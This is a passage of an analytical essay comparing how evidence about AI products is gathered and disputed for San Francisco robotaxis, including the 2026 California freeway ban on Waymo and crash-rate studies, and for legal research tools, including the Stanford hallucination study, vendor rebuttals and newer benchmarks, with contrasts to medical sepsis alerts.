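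Mission Local reported that Waymo said it had trained more than 900 police officers and firefighters to deal with its cars, and that Cruise had made a video on how to dismantle a car blocking the road, which takes three or four people. Many first responders resented this. According to SFist's *Cops, firefighters, and of course tax drivers tee off on self-driving robotaxis* (2023), they said before the vote that it was not their job to "babysit" the vehicles. Nurses at Duke did similar unpaid repair work for a sepsis alert, but their hospital had chosen the product.

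The California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one on August 10 to let Waymo and Cruise collect fares, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). San Francisco challenged the decision, complaining that the commission had checked the applications against minimum requirements from an earlier ruling without asking whether these were still sufficient. The city also objected that the commission had not required the companies to track or report interference with fire crews, so the next hearing would have no better figures.

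In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the victim along the road. Cruise ended its driverless service that month. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) later reported that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was lower than that of human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was much higher.

San Francisco had told the commission that, as of January 2023, most incidents reported to the city involved Cruise. Complaints were therefore concentrated on the company with the worse crash record before researchers published the comparison. But they were an imprecise guide, because monthly reports about Waymo also rose sixfold during 2023, and a growing service will draw more complaints even if its cars are no worse.

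### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars had not hit anything. It then suspended freeway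 rides in other states too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo's driverless cars also did well in comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes two, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. The second, a company report from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

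### How the mileage comparison works

An independent study of Waymo's driving reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities from July 2021 to December 2024.

The hard part is deciding which crashes to count, because companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never report. The researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

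| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | about 50 million | about 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury rate was 81% lower. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it did about the same as human drivers. Its cars rarely hit anyone from behind. They were also rear-ended about 40% less often, so they don't seem to have avoided those crashes by braking abruptly and being struck instead.

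The comparison has several weaknesses:

- **Mileage.** The figures for Waymo come from Waymo, which publishes them voluntarily. Most of its competitors publish too little for anyone to calculate a rate.
- **Roads.** The study left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and there was no mileage data to adjust for this.
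- **Empty cars.** About half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang, who studied crashes from all driverless operators, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone.
- **Deaths.** Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate we would expect only about one in 50 million miles.
- **Crash reports.** The operators write them. When Jang had a language model read the reports, it recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which damage data showed that the driverless car had struck the other party.

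These problems make the exact percentage uncertain, though they probably do not erase so large an advantage. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a rate below that average does not by itself make a car "safe".

### Why an average cannot answer the DMV's question

A crash rate measures how much harm the cars do per mile. The DMV had to decide whether they had a particular fault that was likely to hurt somebody soon. A fleet can have such a fault and still crash much less often than human drivers. Suppose that over 100 million miles human drivers would cause 150 injury crashes and a robotaxi fleet causes 28, which is 81% fewer. Now suppose the fleet has a fault that makes it drive into road works and causes five more crashes, each injuring a construction worker. Its total rises to 33, still 78% below the human figure. If human drivers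 would have injured one worker over the same distance, the fleet is five times as dangerous to construction workers.

The average also leaves out harm without a crash, such as a death in a fire after a stalled car delays the fire engine. As with a widely used medical model, a whole fleet can share one fault, so three Waymo cars in the same closure suggest that others would do the same.

By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said in response to the insurance institute's study that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. A video doesn't show how often an error happens, and the incidents alone don't show that Waymo's cars enter construction zones more often than human drivers do. If regulators banned any system that looked alarming, they could keep one that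 drives more safely than people off the road.

But the DMV cited repeated failures that earlier corrections had not stopped, and its order let Waymo continue on city streets, where the evidence for its cars is strongest. The independent study contains no evidence about freeways, so the freeway ban does not contradict it. A safety engineer would also treat construction zones as a separate hazard and ask for evidence that Waymo had controlled it.

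### Legal research tools and the meaning of "hallucination"

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market for legal research, were then starting to sell their own AI tools. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. A Thomson Reuters executive said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

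*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Stanford University, tested those claims with 202 questions. The team wrote or collected the questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that nobody could accuse it of choosing ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 concerned one jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that the tool should correct.

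The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer's claims. In one exchange, they asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool linked to a real case by a different judge. The citation was genuine, as LexisNexis had promised, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have been wrong.

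| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

Experts agreed more here than they do about sepsis. A fourth evaluator, working only from the written instructions, gave the same verdict as the first three on 85% of a sample of 48 answers. The kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.23 for the physicians in the sepsis survey on their simplest split. An evaluator can check whether the cited case supports the answer, but no document records whether a patient really had sepsis.

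Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake, so counting the answers that contain errors puts longer answers at a disadvantage. The unit of counting also affected the results for Epic's model, which changed depending on whether patients or hourly scores were counted.

### The vendors' reply

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's tool. Magesh and colleagues say Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's practical guides. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on trial*, an executive objected that this product was never meant for researching case law and said the company had now given the team access to the Westlaw tool. Epic similarly claimed that the Michigan researchers had not set up the sepsis model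 as a hospital would.

The objection was partly fair, since a tool that declines questions outside its library is working as intended. But when the researchers tested the recommended product, it hallucinated about twice as often as the one they tested first.

Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), two lawyers graded answers to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Medical researchers use this kind of adjudication too, though the company ran its own privately.

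Both figures could be true. Suppose one search in ten is as hard as Stanford's questions, and the tool gets 42% of those and 95% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy would be about 90%. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not claim to measure the error rate in ordinary use. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. But lawyers most need research help with hard questions. A customer also could not check the company's figure without the questions and grades behind it.

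LexisNexis' *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses* defended the product by saying that the company's promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". By that definition, a link to a real case keeps the promise even if the case contradicts the answer. The article also used the Stanford figures to advertise Lexis+ AI against its rival. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters wanted people in the industry to help set benchmarks and definitions, which would have given sellers a say in what counts as an error.

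### Newer tests

The 2024 error rates are out of date because both companies have replaced or rebuilt those products. Later studies have tested different tools on different tasks, so they cannot show exactly how much has improved.

*VLAIR* (2025) reports a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and librarians graded the replies without knowing their source. Four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their marks for completeness.

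Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. At least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores may therefore overstate how well products across the market perform.

Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, tested the two big vendors' tools again in 2026 with a different team. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to tools marketed as able to survey all fifty states. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. A tool that some of the researchers had helped build got 83%.

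Government lawyers spent more than six months compiling the answer key, but it had gaps. In one category, the researchers' tool found five states that the lawyers had missed. The researchers corrected the key, which raised their tool's score to 92%, but they did not apply the same corrections to the commercial products' scores. They also had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw's tool, which accepted only 300 characters. The commercial tools probably did somewhat better than their scores suggest, but the key would have to contain a great many errors for them to be reliable.

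The argument over how to count hallucinations has also continued. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems built for research. In the best one, which used GPT-5, only 1.5% of statements about European privacy law lacked support, yet 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. A vendor could therefore advertise a much lower error rate than a critic could report for the same system. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a test closer to what a court needs, under which a plausible claim with a real citation is still unreliable unless the cited authority supports it.

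### How courts and bar associations responded

Judges and bar associations mostly regulated lawyers rather than the AI products they used. Magesh and colleagues report that by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had issued orders telling lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Bar associations in California, New York and Florida published guidance based on existing duties. Most American lawyers already had to be competent and supervise non-lawyers who assist them, and the New York guidance adds a duty to understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use.

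These rules give every lawyer a reason to check citations, but they depend on knowledge that lawyers do not have. A lawyer cannot weigh the risks of a tool whose maker publishes no error rates. Checking every statement by hand is safe but uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that there is too little evidence to support lawyers' duties on AI, because the few existing studies cover particular tools and tasks at one point in time.

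The rules did not stop the errors either. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide of court filings with invented citations or faulty legal analysis from AI. Most seem to have come from general chatbots, but specialist tools also produce errors. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

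### What is particular to medicine?

In all three fields, the seller holds the data that would settle the argument: a sepsis model's scores, a fleet's mileage or the questions lawyers type. People in each field also disagree about what to count, and those who use or encounter the product find faults that its headline figure leaves out. Their options for dealing with those faults differ from field to field.

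| | Sepsis alerts | Driverless cars in California | Legal research tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets the errors first | Nurses and doctors | Fire crews, police, road workers | Lawyers, opponents, judges |
| What they can do | Treat the patient differently, within their licence | Report the incident | Correct the brief or punish its author |
| Who can stop the product | The FDA or the hospital | State regulators | Mainly the customer |
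| Main evidence | Accuracy studies and some randomized trials | Crash rates per mile | Graded answers |

Licensing is strong in medicine, but lawyers are licensed too, and one who signs a false brief can lose the right to practise, as a doctor can for careless treatment. Firefighters have no comparable authority over a robotaxi, which helps explain why San Francisco's firefighters lost a vote despite bringing 55 reports to the hearing. Law also has an advantage over hospitals because the opposing side has a motive to check every citation and a judge's finding is usually public, while a hospital can keep its record of bad alerts private.

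Medicine is more unusual in having a regulator that can demand evidence of a product's accuracy before sale and a tradition of randomized trials. No agency has to approve a legal research tool. California requires permits for driverless cars, but San Francisco complained that the conditions were too weak. The car studies compare fleets with human drivers who use different roads at different times, and the legal studies grade answers without following what happened to the client. A hospital can at least switch on a sepsis alert in some wards and not others, as the Saudi researchers did, and compare how many patients survive.
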